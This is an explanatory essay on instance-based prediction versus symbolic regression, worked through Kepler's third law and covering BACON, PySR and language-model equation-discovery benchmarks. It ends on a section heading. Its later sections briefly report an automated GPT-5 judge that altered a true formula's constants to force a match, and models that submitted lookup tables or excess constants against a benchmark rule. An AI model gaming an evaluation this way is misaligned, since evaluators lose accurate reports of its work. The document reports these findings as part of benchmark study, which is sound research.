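# Predicting from stored examples versus finding a readable equation: what is lost and gained in interpretability

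## Predicting from stored examples and predicting from a formula

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other numbers, for example a car's fuel economy from its weight and engine size. A program receives examples that pair inputs with outcomes, then predicts the outcomes for new inputs. An instance-based predictor stores the examples and combines the outcomes of those most similar to the new case. Symbolic regression, also called equation discovery, searches for a mathematical expression that is both accurate and short. Both can predict well, but instance-based prediction leaves a person with a set of examples and a rule for comparing them, while symbolic regression leaves them with an equation.

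Judging by resemblance is the older idea. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace it to the *Book of Optics*, in which Alhazen used it in the early eleventh century to explain how people recognise what they see. The statisticians Fix and Hodges stated it formally in 1951. Scientists have also fitted formulas by hand for centuries, but automated search for them is recent. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) credits John Koza's 1992 work with making it popular, and describes its appeal to physicists as "automating Kepler".

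### Stored examples

The simplest instance-based predictor is k-nearest neighbours, or k-NN. For a new input x, the query, it finds the k stored examples closest to x and averages their outcomes:

ŷ(x) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

Suppose k is 3 and the three cars most like a new one travel 28, 30 and 35 miles on a gallon. The prediction is their average, 31 miles. For a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, the average is the share of neighbours with a "yes", and the program predicts "yes" when that share is at least half.

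Training consists of saving the examples. The computation happens at query time, when a plain implementation calculates the distance from the query to each of the n stored examples. The user has to choose k. With k = 1 the method reproduces every training outcome, including the noise, and with k = n it predicts the overall average for every query. Users normally choose a value in between by testing several on held-out examples.

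A common refinement gives closer examples more weight:

ŷ(x) = (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = K(distance from x to xᵢ, divided by h)

Here K is a function that shrinks as its argument grows, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With the bell-shaped function K(s) = exp(−s²/2), an example at distance h from the query has a weight of 0.61 and one at distance 3h has a weight of 0.01.

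Locally weighted regression goes a step further and fits a small model around each query. In the linear version, which Uysal and Güvenir (1999), in *An overview of regression techniques for knowledge discovery*, set out, the program chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (xᵢβ − yᵢ)² · K(distance from xᵢ to the query)

This is an ordinary straight-line fit in which distant examples have little weight. The program takes the line's value at the query as its prediction, then discards the line and fits a new one for the next query. The line's slope helps most near the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side of the query and a plain average is skewed.

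All three versions need a distance measure, the rule that determines how similar two examples are, and choosing it involves much of the human judgement in an instance-based predictor. The usual choice is straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the lists of inputs. This distance depends on units, so switching from tonnes to kilograms multiplies every difference in weight by a thousand and can change which cars are neighbours. Uysal and Güvenir's basic algorithm therefore rescales each input to run from 0 to 1. This treats all inputs as equally relevant, so an irrelevant input counts as much as a relevant one. Users can weight the inputs, design a special distance (such as one that stretches two time series into alignment) or have a program learn one from data. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of distance can make prediction impossible.

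### A search over formulas

In ordinary regression a person fixes the shape of the formula before seeing the data. The shape might be a straight line, y = a + bx, and the computer then finds only the constants a and b. Such a shape is a predefined form. Symbolic regression, as Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, explains it, moves the operators and their order into the search as well. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, write the goal as a single quantity to minimise over all candidate formulas f:

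Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ · C(f)

The sum is the squared error on the examples. C(f) measures the formula's complexity, often by counting its symbols. For example, a + bx has five (a, +, b, × and x). The number λ sets how much the squared error must fall to justify each added unit of complexity. Without this penalty, the search would be pointless, because a polynomial with enough terms passes exactly through any set of points and usually predicts badly between and beyond them.

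The data don't determine λ. Many programs don't set it and instead return an accuracy-complexity front, the list of expressions for which no other candidate is both shorter and more accurate. The user then picks one. Desmond objects that this choice has no rigorous justification and can radically change the result.

The search is also hard. In the AI Feynman benchmark, a set of physics equations used to test these programs, the longest formula has 40 symbols when drawn as a tree. Ibata and colleagues calculate that filling in that tree alone with the available operators and variables gives about 1.4 × 10³² candidates. The general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. Most programs therefore sample the possible formulas, typically by mutating and recombining them over many generations, and can miss the correct one. Desmond reports a test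 of six programs on 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve with one variable. Only the program that tried every formula up to a set length found the equation in its simplest form. Another found a longer version, and the other four returned approximations. Newer systems do much better on clean data. For example, Ibata and colleagues' program, NestyNet-SR, recovered all 120 equations in the AI Feynman benchmark when the data had no noise.

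### Why stored examples are not a summary

A summary of the data is a description much shorter than the data from which a person could recover them approximately. Information theory has a way to measure this. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) explains it with a sender who wants to email a column of outcomes to a receiver in as few bits as possible, when both already have the inputs. The sender could type out every outcome. If the outcomes follow a pattern, it is cheaper to send a model first and then only the errors the model leaves, which are smaller numbers and need fewer digits. The total cost is the description length:

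L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the description of the model, or hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the description of the data once the receiver has the model. The best model has the smallest total. This measures accuracy and brevity in the same unit, so the user no longer has to decide by taste how much accuracy to trade for brevity.

The bell curve in Desmond's test shows how much space a formula can save. The winning formula was y = θ₁ × θ₀^(x × x), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. Its structure has seven symbols of four kinds, which under Desmond's coding scheme takes 7 × log 4, or about 9.7 natural units of information (14 bits). The two constants take somewhat more. With the formula, the receiver can recompute 100,000 outcomes almost exactly.

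k-NN saves nothing under the same accounting, because the receiver cannot run the predictor without the stored examples, which are the data. L(H) is then as large as the message it was supposed to shorten. A user can compress the examples by thinning them out or merging similar ones, but the result is usually a smaller set of examples, not a statement about how inputs relate to outcomes. The sender could also transmit outcomes one at a time while the receiver predicts each from those already received. That saves bits if the predictions are good, but the receiver still ends up with the full data set and no shorter description of it.

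Hastie, Friedman and Tibshirani (2001) reached much the same conclusion from experience in their standard textbook treatment, *Prototype Methods and Nearest-Neighbors*. They write that nearest-neighbour methods "typically aren't useful for understanding the nature of the relationship" between inputs and outcome, yet "as black box prediction engines, they can be very effective". A black box here is a predictor whose outputs a person can use without being able to read off the overall relation between inputs and outputs. The label is slightly odd for k-NN because every step of the procedure is in plain view, although inspecting the procedure doesn't reveal the shape of the relation.

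However, the formula that compresses the data best may still be false. Desmond ran the exhaustive search on 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. The formula with the shortest description was simpler than the Friedmann equation, which standard cosmology predicts, and beat it by 7.12 natural units, or odds of about 1,240 to 1. Desmond does not conclude that standard cosmology is wrong. The two formulas nearly coincide over the range of the measurements, and the simpler one scores better when data are few. Treating the winning formula as a law of nature and using it far outside that range could give badly wrong predictions.

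### Two senses of "no predefined form"

Advocates of both approaches say their method needs no predefined form, but they mean different things by this. A k-NN user never writes down a formula and mainly assumes that nearby inputs have similar outcomes. Mathematicians often state this assumption as a Lipschitz condition, which requires the true outcomes at two points to differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. Almost any smooth curve satisfies this condition, including curves that no short formula describes.

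The formula that symbolic regression produces depends on which operations the user allows and how the program penalises complexity. If the list of operations contains no sine or cosine, a search for a short description of a pendulum's swing will produce a clumsy substitute. The effect of the penalty is clear in another of Desmond's applications, which sought a formula for the energy of the field that may have driven the very early expansion of the universe. With a penalty on length alone, the best-scoring formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond thinks is unlikely to come from any sensible physical theory. With a penalty that favoured combinations of operators common in published theories, the best-scoring formula was θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) under one list of operations and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) under another. This case is extreme because there were only three measured numbers to fit, but the user's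 choices also affect the result in milder cases.

### What the freedom buys and what it costs

k-NN avoids the error that comes from choosing the wrong form of equation. A straight line fitted to a curved relation stays wrong however many examples are added. With k-NN, more examples bring a query's neighbours closer to it and their outcomes closer to the right one. *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, derives the limit that the error approaches. The minimum squared error, which even a perfect predictor would make, is σ², the variance of the noise in the outcomes. For a fixed k, the squared error of k-NN approaches (1 + 1/k)σ² as the data grow, which is twice the minimum for k = 1 and 10 per cent above it for k = 10. If k also grows, but more slowly than the number of examples, the error approaches the minimum. Symbolic regression has no comparable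 guarantee unless the right formula, or a good approximation to it, lies within the space that the program searches.

Predicting from stored examples can take a lot of data. Averaging k noisy outcomes leaves a noise error of σ²/k, which shrinks as k grows, but a larger k also brings in more distant neighbours. With n examples and d inputs, the k nearest extend to a distance of roughly (k/n)^(1/d), and under the Lipschitz condition the squared error from using them in place of the query point can reach about (k/n)^(2/d). The best compromise is a k that grows as n^(2/(2+d)). The squared error beyond the unavoidable noise then falls as n^(−2/(2+d)), so halving it takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as many examples.

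| Number of inputs | Data needed to halve the squared error | Share of each input's range spanned by a neighbourhood holding 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 1% |
| 2 | 4 times | 10% |
| 5 | 11 times | 40% |
| 10 | 64 times | 63% |

The last column, which assumes examples spread evenly over a cube, shows the reason. In ten dimensions, a box that captures one example in a hundred must cover 63 per cent of the range of every input, so the examples inside it are hardly close to one another. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. A formula of the right form largely avoids it. Doubling the data halves the excess error of a correct linear model, whether it has two inputs or ten.

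The rate in the table is a worst case, and faster rates are often possible in practice. *Minimum discrepancy principle strategy for choosing k in k-NN regression* (2020) gives it as the best rate any method can guarantee under the Lipschitz condition alone. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), fitting a local polynomial can achieve a faster rate than plain averaging when the relation is smoother. The number of columns in the data can also overstate the difficulty. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that the rate depends on the dimension of the region the examples occupy near the query. If ten measurements of a machine are all determined by two settings, k-NN behaves as though there were about two inputs.

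More data from the same range does not help k-NN extrapolate, or predict for inputs outside that range. k-NN predicts an average of stored outcomes, which can never be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. If outcomes keep rising beyond the range of the data, its predictions level off. A formula can predict values beyond the stored outcomes, and these predictions will be correct if it has captured the relation but may be far off otherwise.

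### One prediction and the whole relation

Chen and Shah count interpretability among the reasons that nearest-neighbour methods remain popular, while Uysal and Güvenir say the methods' most important drawback is that they produce no model to help a person interpret the training set. Both are right, because Chen and Shah mean interpreting a single prediction and Uysal and Güvenir mean interpreting the relation as a whole. For a single prediction, the program can display the neighbours it used, and a person can check whether they are really comparable and, if the prediction was wrong, see what caused the error. Chen and Shah consider this vital in fields such as health care, where a mistaken decision can have serious consequences.

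In the car example, the three neighbours fully explain the prediction of 31 miles per gallon, but they don't show how much more fuel a car generally uses when it weighs 100 kilograms more. A user could query the predictor many times and plot the results, which works for one or two inputs, but with ten inputs, trying ten values of each in every combination takes ten billion queries. With a short formula, the user can read the effect of weight directly, check that the units agree and work out what happens at extreme values. But the formula contains no record of the cases behind it, so the user can't tell from it when a query is unlike anything in the data. A short formula can also be hard to understand, as the nested exponentials above show.

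Nobody has to choose one approach exclusively. Quinlan (1993), in *Combining Instance-Based and Model-Based Learning*, proposed an early combination. The program finds the three stored cases most similar to the query, and a fitted model M then corrects each one for the ways in which it differs from the query. If a neighbour P has the known outcome V(P), the program uses

V(P) − (M(P) − M(query))

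in place of V(P) and averages the three corrected values. If the model predicts that the neighbour should do 2 miles per gallon better than the new car, the program takes 2 off the neighbour's figure.

Quinlan tested this on eight data sets, including car prices, fuel economy and Boston house values, with three kinds of model: linear regression, small neural networks, and trees with a linear formula at each leaf. Each combination was compared with the model alone and with the neighbours alone, making 48 comparisons. The combination was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in five. For the trees, adding the neighbours reduced average relative error (squared error as a percentage of that from always guessing the mean) from 21.0 to 16.5 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for the neighbours alone. The combination is harder to interpret, because a person must keep both the model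 and all the cases, and the model alone no longer accounts for the prediction.

Two of the five failures came on artificial data generated by two linear formulas plus noise. The trees and the networks had already come close to the true formulas, so adding neighbours only brought the noise back in. The other three came from predicting the biological activity of small protein fragments using only the names of their amino acids. The models had treated the randomly ordered names as ranks on a scale, and the uncorrected neighbours beat every combination.

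## Kepler's third law: six planets, a neighbour method and an equation search

Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to go round the Sun to its average distance from the Sun. Johannes Kepler published it in 1619, when astronomers knew of six planets. If a is the distance in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun) and T is the period in years, the law is

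T² = a³, or T = a^1.5

The example is small enough to work by hand, and astronomers later discovered other bodies that provide a test. An instance-based predictor would store this table:

| Planet | Distance (astronomical units) | Period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 |

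### Uranus and Ceres

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. It lies 19.19 units from the Sun, about twice as far out as Saturn, and takes 84.0 years to orbit it. Kepler's law predicts 84.1 years. With k = 1, k-NN copies the period of the nearest stored planet, Saturn, and predicts 29.5 years. With k = 2, it averages the periods of Saturn and Jupiter and predicts 20.7 years, and larger values of k do worse.

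Uranus is a hard test for stored examples because it lies outside their range. Ceres, a dwarf planet discovered in 1801, lies within that range, at 2.77 units, between Mars and Jupiter. Its period is 4.6 years. The nearest stored planet is Mars, so k-NN with k = 1 predicts 1.88 years. Adding a second neighbour worsens the prediction to 1.44 years, because the Earth is closer to Ceres than Jupiter is and its shorter period lowers the average.

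Both predictions improve if the user switches to a logarithmic scale. Equal steps on this scale stand for equal ratios, so two planets are close if the ratio of their distances from the Sun is close to 1. Ceres is 1.82 times as far out as Mars and 2.77 times as far out as the Earth, and Jupiter is 1.88 times as far out as Ceres. The two nearest neighbours of Ceres are now Mars and Jupiter. Averaging the logarithms of their periods amounts to taking the geometric mean, √(1.881 × 11.86), which is 4.72 years.

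The logarithmic average does not help predict Uranus's period, since it still falls between the periods of Jupiter and Saturn. Extending a local straight line through Jupiter and Saturn to Uranus works better, giving 84.2 years on logarithmic scales and 68.7 on ordinary scales.

| Method | Uranus (true period 84.0) | Ceres (true period 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest planet | 29.5 | 1.88 |
| Average of the two nearest | 20.7 | 1.44 |
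| Average of the two nearest, logarithmic scales | 18.7 | 4.72 |
| Line through the two nearest, logarithmic scales | 84.2 | 4.61 |
| T = a^1.5 | 84.1 | 4.61 |

The line works so well because taking logarithms of Kepler's law gives log T = 1.5 log a, a straight line with slope 1.5. The line through Mars and Jupiter has a slope of 1.4996. A user who picks logarithmic scales has therefore already assumed a large part of the law, that period varies as some power of distance, and only has to estimate the power from the data. The user might pick these scales without knowing any astronomy, since the periods span a factor of 122 and statisticians routinely take logarithms of such data. But the good prediction comes from the choice of distance measure as much as from the stored planets.

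With these scales, the neighbour method predicts about as well as the law, but it doesn't show the user the law. To find it, the user would have to calculate the slope between each pair of neighbouring planets and notice that all five slopes lie between 1.498 and 1.502, after which they would no longer need the table.

The law can also be used for orbits that aren't in the table. It implies that a planet twice as far from the Sun as another takes 2.83 times as long to orbit, however far out the nearer planet is. The same power holds for the moons of Jupiter, although the constant is different. Callisto is about 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io is, and takes about 9.4 times as long to orbit. Isaac Newton later explained both cases with the law of gravitation, which researchers have since looked for inside neural networks trained on orbits.

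A short formula that fits six planets may still be a coincidence. Bode's law, from the eighteenth century, gives the planets' distances as a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. For the missing n = 3 it gives 2.8 units, close to Ceres, and for n = 6 it gives 19.6, close to Uranus. The next value is 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Kepler's law gives Neptune a period of 164.9 years, against a true value of 164.8. Before Neptune was discovered in 1846, both formulas had matched newly discovered bodies, but Newton's theory explained only Kepler's.

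### BACON's three rules

Pat Langley wrote the first version of BACON, a program that looks for laws in tables of numbers, in the 1970s, and developed it with Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the rules by which it relates two quantities X and Y:

- If X rises as Y rises, define the ratio X/Y and examine its values.
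- If X rises as Y falls, define the product XY and examine its values.
- If the values of a quantity are nearly constant, propose that it always has this value.

BACON treats each ratio or product it defines like an original measurement, so it can apply its rules to their own results. For a falling object, distance D rises with time t, so BACON defines the ratio D/t. This ratio also rises with t, so BACON divides by t again to get D/t². In Langley and Zytkow's example, the values of D/t² all lie between 9.75 and 9.83, and BACON proposes that D/t² is constant, as Galileo had found.

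The rules need one more step for the planets. The table below shows the rules applied to the distances and periods given above, where P is the period, as in BACON's notation.

| Planet | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 0.32 | 3.09 | 0.999 |

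D and P rise together, so BACON defines the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two terms to get D³/P². The values of D³/P² are all within about 0.2 per cent of 1, so the third rule applies and BACON arrives at Kepler's third law.

BACON reaches the law after defining only three new quantities because each pattern in the numbers determines the next step. It needs only multiplication and division because it looks for a combination of both columns that stays constant, whereas a formula for the period, T = a × √a, requires a square root. However, BACON can find only laws that a chain of such patterns leads to.

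BACON.4 extends the method to more than two quantities by varying one at a time. Langley and Zytkow, who treat this version at length, use the example of Black's law, which gives the final temperature when someone mixes two substances. BACON first varies the temperature of one substance and finds that the final temperature is a straight-line function of it. It repeats this for several temperatures of the other substance, then treats the slopes and intercepts of those lines as new data and looks for laws among them. Next it varies the masses. When the program switches from water to mercury or alcohol, the numbers in these laws change, and no measured quantity explains the change. So BACON assigns each substance its own number, which physicists call its specific heat (1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol), and finds that the same numbers work in new combinations of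 substances.

Such a law does not include the range in which it holds. Jan Zytkow's program FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON, therefore looked for that range as well. After finding a law, it raised an input in doubling steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the interval to locate the boundary. For 0.1 kilograms of water at 30 degrees mixed with 5 kilograms of mercury, it found that Black's law held for mercury between −18 and 142 degrees. It then looked for a law describing the boundaries and found that the upper limit was 160 minus 0.6 times the temperature of the water.

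### Who chose the columns?

Kepler started from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky, and turning those angles into distances from the Sun required a Sun-centred model of the planets. Someone also had to suspect that average distance and period were the quantities to compare, out of everything astronomers could measure or calculate about a planet. BACON's developers made these choices before the program ran, so it started from a table of distances and periods.

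Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, use BACON as a leading example of this fault in artificial intelligence. They argue that programs given hand-coded representations skip the process by which people make sense of raw data, and so give a distorted picture of human thought. In their view, choosing what to compare is much of the discovery. They reject the possible defence that BACON models only the later stage of discovery and that another module could supply the columns, because they think perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

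Langley and Zytkow had already conceded part of this, writing that the user gives BACON its independent quantities and the values to try, and that the program does not adapt its experiments to what it observes. They regard this as a limit that later programs could remove. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave the same task to 14 people, who saw the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They searched mainly among possible functions, with rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

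The experiment is good evidence against the claim that BACON's search is nothing like human reasoning. It doesn't address the complaint that BACON was given prepared columns, because the experimenters prepared the columns for the participants too. The same complaint applies to every equation search that starts from a table, and to the neighbour method, which owed much of its success to the choice of logarithmic scales.

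### A genetic search on the same data

PySR, a free and widely used program that Miles Cranmer first released in 2020, relies on random variation and selection, whereas BACON follows fixed rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes how PySR works.

PySR represents each formula as a tree. The tree for a × √a has a multiplication sign at the top, with two branches. One ends in a, and the other leads to a square-root sign with another a beneath it. This tree has four nodes, and by default PySR measures a formula's complexity by its number of nodes. PySR starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 very small random formulas, such as 3.2 + a, and then repeats the following steps many thousands of times.

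1. **Selection.** The program draws 12 formulas at random from a population and ranks them by how well they fit. The best one wins with a probability of 90 per cent, the second-best with 9 per cent, and so on.
2. **Mutation.** It copies the winner and makes a random change, such as replacing an operator, inserting or deleting part of the tree, or altering a constant. It may reject a change that worsens the fit, and becomes stricter about this as the round goes on.
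3. **Crossover.** In about one case in a hundred, it instead picks two winners and swaps a branch of one for a branch of the other.
4. **Replacement.** The new formula takes the place of the oldest one in the population. Removing the oldest and not the worst keeps the population from settling too early on one type of formula.

After a round of these steps, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and fits the constants in each with a standard optimiser. It leaves simplification until then because a useless formula can be a step towards a useful one. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but one more mutation can turn it into x × x − x × y. Fitting the constants separately matters because random changes alone would take a very long time to turn 3.2 into 2.844. Finally, some formulas move between populations.

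If the user allows addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, such a search could get from the six planets to Kepler's law in the following way. A mutation changes the plus sign in 3.2 + a to a multiplication sign. The optimiser then adjusts the constant to get 2.84 × a, which has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.09 years. Another formula in the population is √a + 1.7. Crossover replaces the 2.84 with the √a from this formula to give √a × a, which has a typical error of 0.005 years, or less than two days.

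The search doesn't stop there. For the planets, the accuracy-complexity front that PySR returns would include these:

| Nodes | Formula for T | Typical error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 8.58 |
| 3 | 2.84 × a | 2.09 |
| 4 | a × √a | 0.0046 |
| 6 | 1.0001 × a × √a | 0.0043 |

The formula 0.334 × a × a, with five nodes and an error of 1.33 years, is not on the front because a × √a is both shorter and more accurate. The choice is easy here because one extra node cuts the error by a factor of about 450, and two more nodes barely reduce it further. With noisier data, the error usually falls less steeply, and the user has to use more judgement.

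Such searches also tend to fill up with formulas of one size. PySR counteracts this by penalizing a given complexity more heavily when more formulas in the population have it. The user can also redefine complexity. Cranmer argues for this because a function that looks ordinary to a particle physicist may baffle someone who studies fluids, so no single count of symbols measures how readable a formula is.

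Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine laws that scientists first found in data, including Kepler's. Each program had five attempts at each law, with an hour on eight processor cores. PySR found Kepler's law in all five attempts, and a program called DSR found it in four. Operon, a genetic program like PySR, came close in all five but got a constant wrong. The other three never found it. One of them, a neural network trained on billions of random formulas, found none of the nine laws. PySR found seven of the nine in every attempt and never found the other two, Planck's law of radiation and the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

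Two features of the test favour PySR. Cranmer wrote the program and knew how to run it, and counted the other programs' crashes as failures. Cranmer also checked the results by eye and counted a success if the right law appeared anywhere on the front, whereas a scientist who doesn't yet know the law has to pick it out from the other equations. PySR found Bode's law, one of the nine, every time, which shows that the program can recover a compact pattern but not whether the pattern is a law of nature.

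### Language models that propose equations

Genetic search ignores what the columns mean, so it would treat "distance from the Sun" and "price of fish" alike. Large language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks, and since 2024 researchers have used them to suggest formulas that a scientist might think of.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these systems. In LLM-SR, the language model reads a description of the problem and its variables and writes the outline of an equation as a short computer program. The system fits the outline to the data, keeps the best attempts in several populations and uses them to prompt the model for better ones. LaSR adds a language model to PySR. The model describes in words what the successful formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide the next round of the search. *Think like a Scientist*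 (2026) criticises earlier systems for jumping from data to formula without the intermediate steps that scientists take, and presents a system in which the model runs physics tools on the data before it proposes an equation.

Kepler's law is a poor test of such systems. Given columns of planetary distances and periods, any capable language model can write T = a^1.5 without using the numbers. The formula would be correct and readable, and its fit to the six planets would be evidence for it. But this success would not indicate that the system could find an unpublished law.

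There is good evidence that language models recall known formulas. When Shojaee and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, propose formulas for 100 equations from the AI Feynman benchmark, the error dropped sharply within the first few attempts. A real search would have reduced it more gradually. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested recall directly by giving models the names, units and typical ranges of the variables, with no data, and asking for the formula. OpenAI's GPT-6 gave the correct formula in at least three of five tries for 76 per cent of the Feynman equations. These equations remain a reasonable test for programs given only numbers, but a language model's score on them reflects both search and memory.

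### How LLM-SRBench blocks recall

Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench to separate the two. It has 239 problems in two sets.

The first set, LSR-Transform, contains 111 rearranged versions of the Feynman equations. The researchers picked one of the inputs of an equation and solved for it algebraically. Rearranged this way, Kepler's law would give distance from period, in the less familiar form a = T^(2/3). The researchers dropped equations that they could not solve and problems that a language model could answer without data. They also kept the new formulas about as long as the originals, so that length alone would not explain any drop in scores. Scores still dropped considerably, even for the shortest formulas.

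The second set, LSR-Synth, has 128 problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Each combines familiar terms with an invented one, so no textbook contains the complete formula. For example, a reaction's rate might depend on the concentration A through the usual term −kA and an unusual one, kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o suggested the terms and judged whether the resulting formulas were new. The formulas were then solved numerically to confirm that they behaved sensibly, and two experts checked that they were plausible.

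The first results, from early 2025, are now mainly of historical interest because they used older language models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Each system could call its model 1,000 times per problem. The table gives the best score of any system on each set, so the figures in a row can come from different systems.

| Problems | Right formula, without data | Right formula, with data | All test predictions within 10% |
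|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged Feynman equations | 7.2% | 31.5% | 50.5% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Biology | 0% | 25.3% | 58.3% |
| Physics | 4.5% | 9.9% | 36.4% |
| Materials science | 0% | 28.1% | 88.3% |

The low scores without data suggest that the design blocked simple recall. The gap between the last two columns matters more for interpretability. In materials science, the best system predicted every test point to within 10 per cent in 88 per cent of problems, but no system found the right formula in more than 28 per cent. Most of the accurate formulas were therefore readable but wrong about how the data arose. Systems that found more of the right formulas also tended to predict better outside the range of the training data.

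Deciding whether two formulas are the same is difficult. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and it agreed with human evaluators on 94.6 per cent of 130 problems. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 and reports that an automated judge altered the constants in the true formula to make a match. After the instructions were changed to prevent this, all the methods tested had single-digit scores. This makes it hard to compare different papers' scores for finding the right formula.

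### A new formula made of old parts

Later systems made quick progress on the synthetic problems. One measure is the share of problems in which a system predicts at least 95 per cent of test points to within 1 per cent. SR-Scientist, in which a language model writes and runs its own code to analyse the data, scored 63.6 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for LLM-SR and 29.5 per cent for PySR. The language model's scientific knowledge is one possible explanation for the improvement.

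Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, tested that explanation with a method that used no scientific knowledge, not even the meaning of the variables. They drew up a fixed list of building blocks: each variable, its square and cube, its sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, a power of it with an adjustable exponent, and some products of variables. For a problem with three variables, the list had 60 entries. Their program started with a linear formula, tried adding each entry in turn, refitted all the constants, kept the best addition and repeated this up to five times. It reached the 1 per cent standard in 77.7 per cent of problems, more than any published system in their comparison.

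Yao and colleagues then let a language model add suggestions to the list, but the score, 77.3 per cent, showed no real change. The suggestions helped only when the team first cut the list down to powers and products, which solved 27.5 per cent of the problems alone and 58.1 per cent with the model's help. Knowing what the variables meant helped the model somewhat. Using only its own suggestions, it solved 49.8 per cent of problems when given the real names and 41.1 per cent when given only x₁ and x₂. But the fixed list had also found nearly everything the model found.

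Yao and colleagues' critique of LLM-SRBench is narrow. They accept that the benchmark prevents models from reciting complete formulas, but they argue that a high score is no evidence of scientific insight if a formula is new as a whole but all its parts are standard. The comparison with other systems is also uneven, because the methods had different computing budgets and searched different kinds of formula. The fixed list was much better at predicting than at finding the right formula, which it did in only 19.8 per cent of problems by a strict standard.

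### Results with current models

Much of the work on LLM-SRBench still uses small models. *L2G-SR*, from October 2026, reports the best results so far on all five of its groups of problems for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, which are far weaker than the leading models. Huang and colleagues give a better picture of what the leading models can do. In September 2026 they published a test of 14 models, including GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. The models could write and run code for up to 30 turns.

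In one half of the test, the models received real data and had to find a formula that predicted new data better than the best published one. On average, GPT-6's formulas did about as well as the published ones. GPT-6 beat the published formula 59 per cent of the time on the 46 problems where no model could recite it, and 36 per cent of the time on the 11 where every model could. A model seems more likely to settle for a good formula if it can already recite it.

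The other half tested discovery in the strict sense. Huang and colleagues took a published formula, altered its structure in a scientifically plausible way and built a simulator that followed the altered law, with realistic noise. In one problem, they added a term for the gradual loss of energy with distance to a formula for earthquake shaking. The models began with no data and chose which experiments to run.

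GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 per cent of problems, and GPT-4o-mini in none. GPT-6 did almost as well, at 39 per cent, on the problems whose published formula no model could recite, so memory does not explain its result. Averaged over all 14 models, complete recovery was 12 to 13 per cent whether the published formula was famous or obscure. Fame did help the models find the part of the formula that had not been altered. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all 14 models found the textbook formula but missed the added structure.

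So current models can find laws that they cannot have read, though not yet reliably. It is less clear how much of this depends on scientific knowledge. Huang and colleagues left classical equation search out of their comparison, so they had no baseline like Yao and colleagues' fixed list to show how many of the hidden laws a program without such knowledge would have found. The models also ran at medium reasoning effort and might have done better at a higher setting.

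Huang and colleagues required each answer to be a computer program. A program can contain a table of stored values, so an instance-based predictor could have passed as a scientific law. To prevent this, they gave no credit for scientific validity to any submission that relied on lookup tables or an excessive number of fitted constants. GPT-6 broke this rule in 0.8 per cent of problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 per cent.

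Even a genuine formula that fitted the data well could be scientifically invalid. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the one with the better fit also had the more scientifically valid formula only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties in validity as half, which is little better than chance. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula failed the validity check because it contained a resonance peak, a sharp rise at a particular energy, that does not exist. The problem was not visible in the error score, but a physicist could find the term responsible by reading the formula.

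## A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

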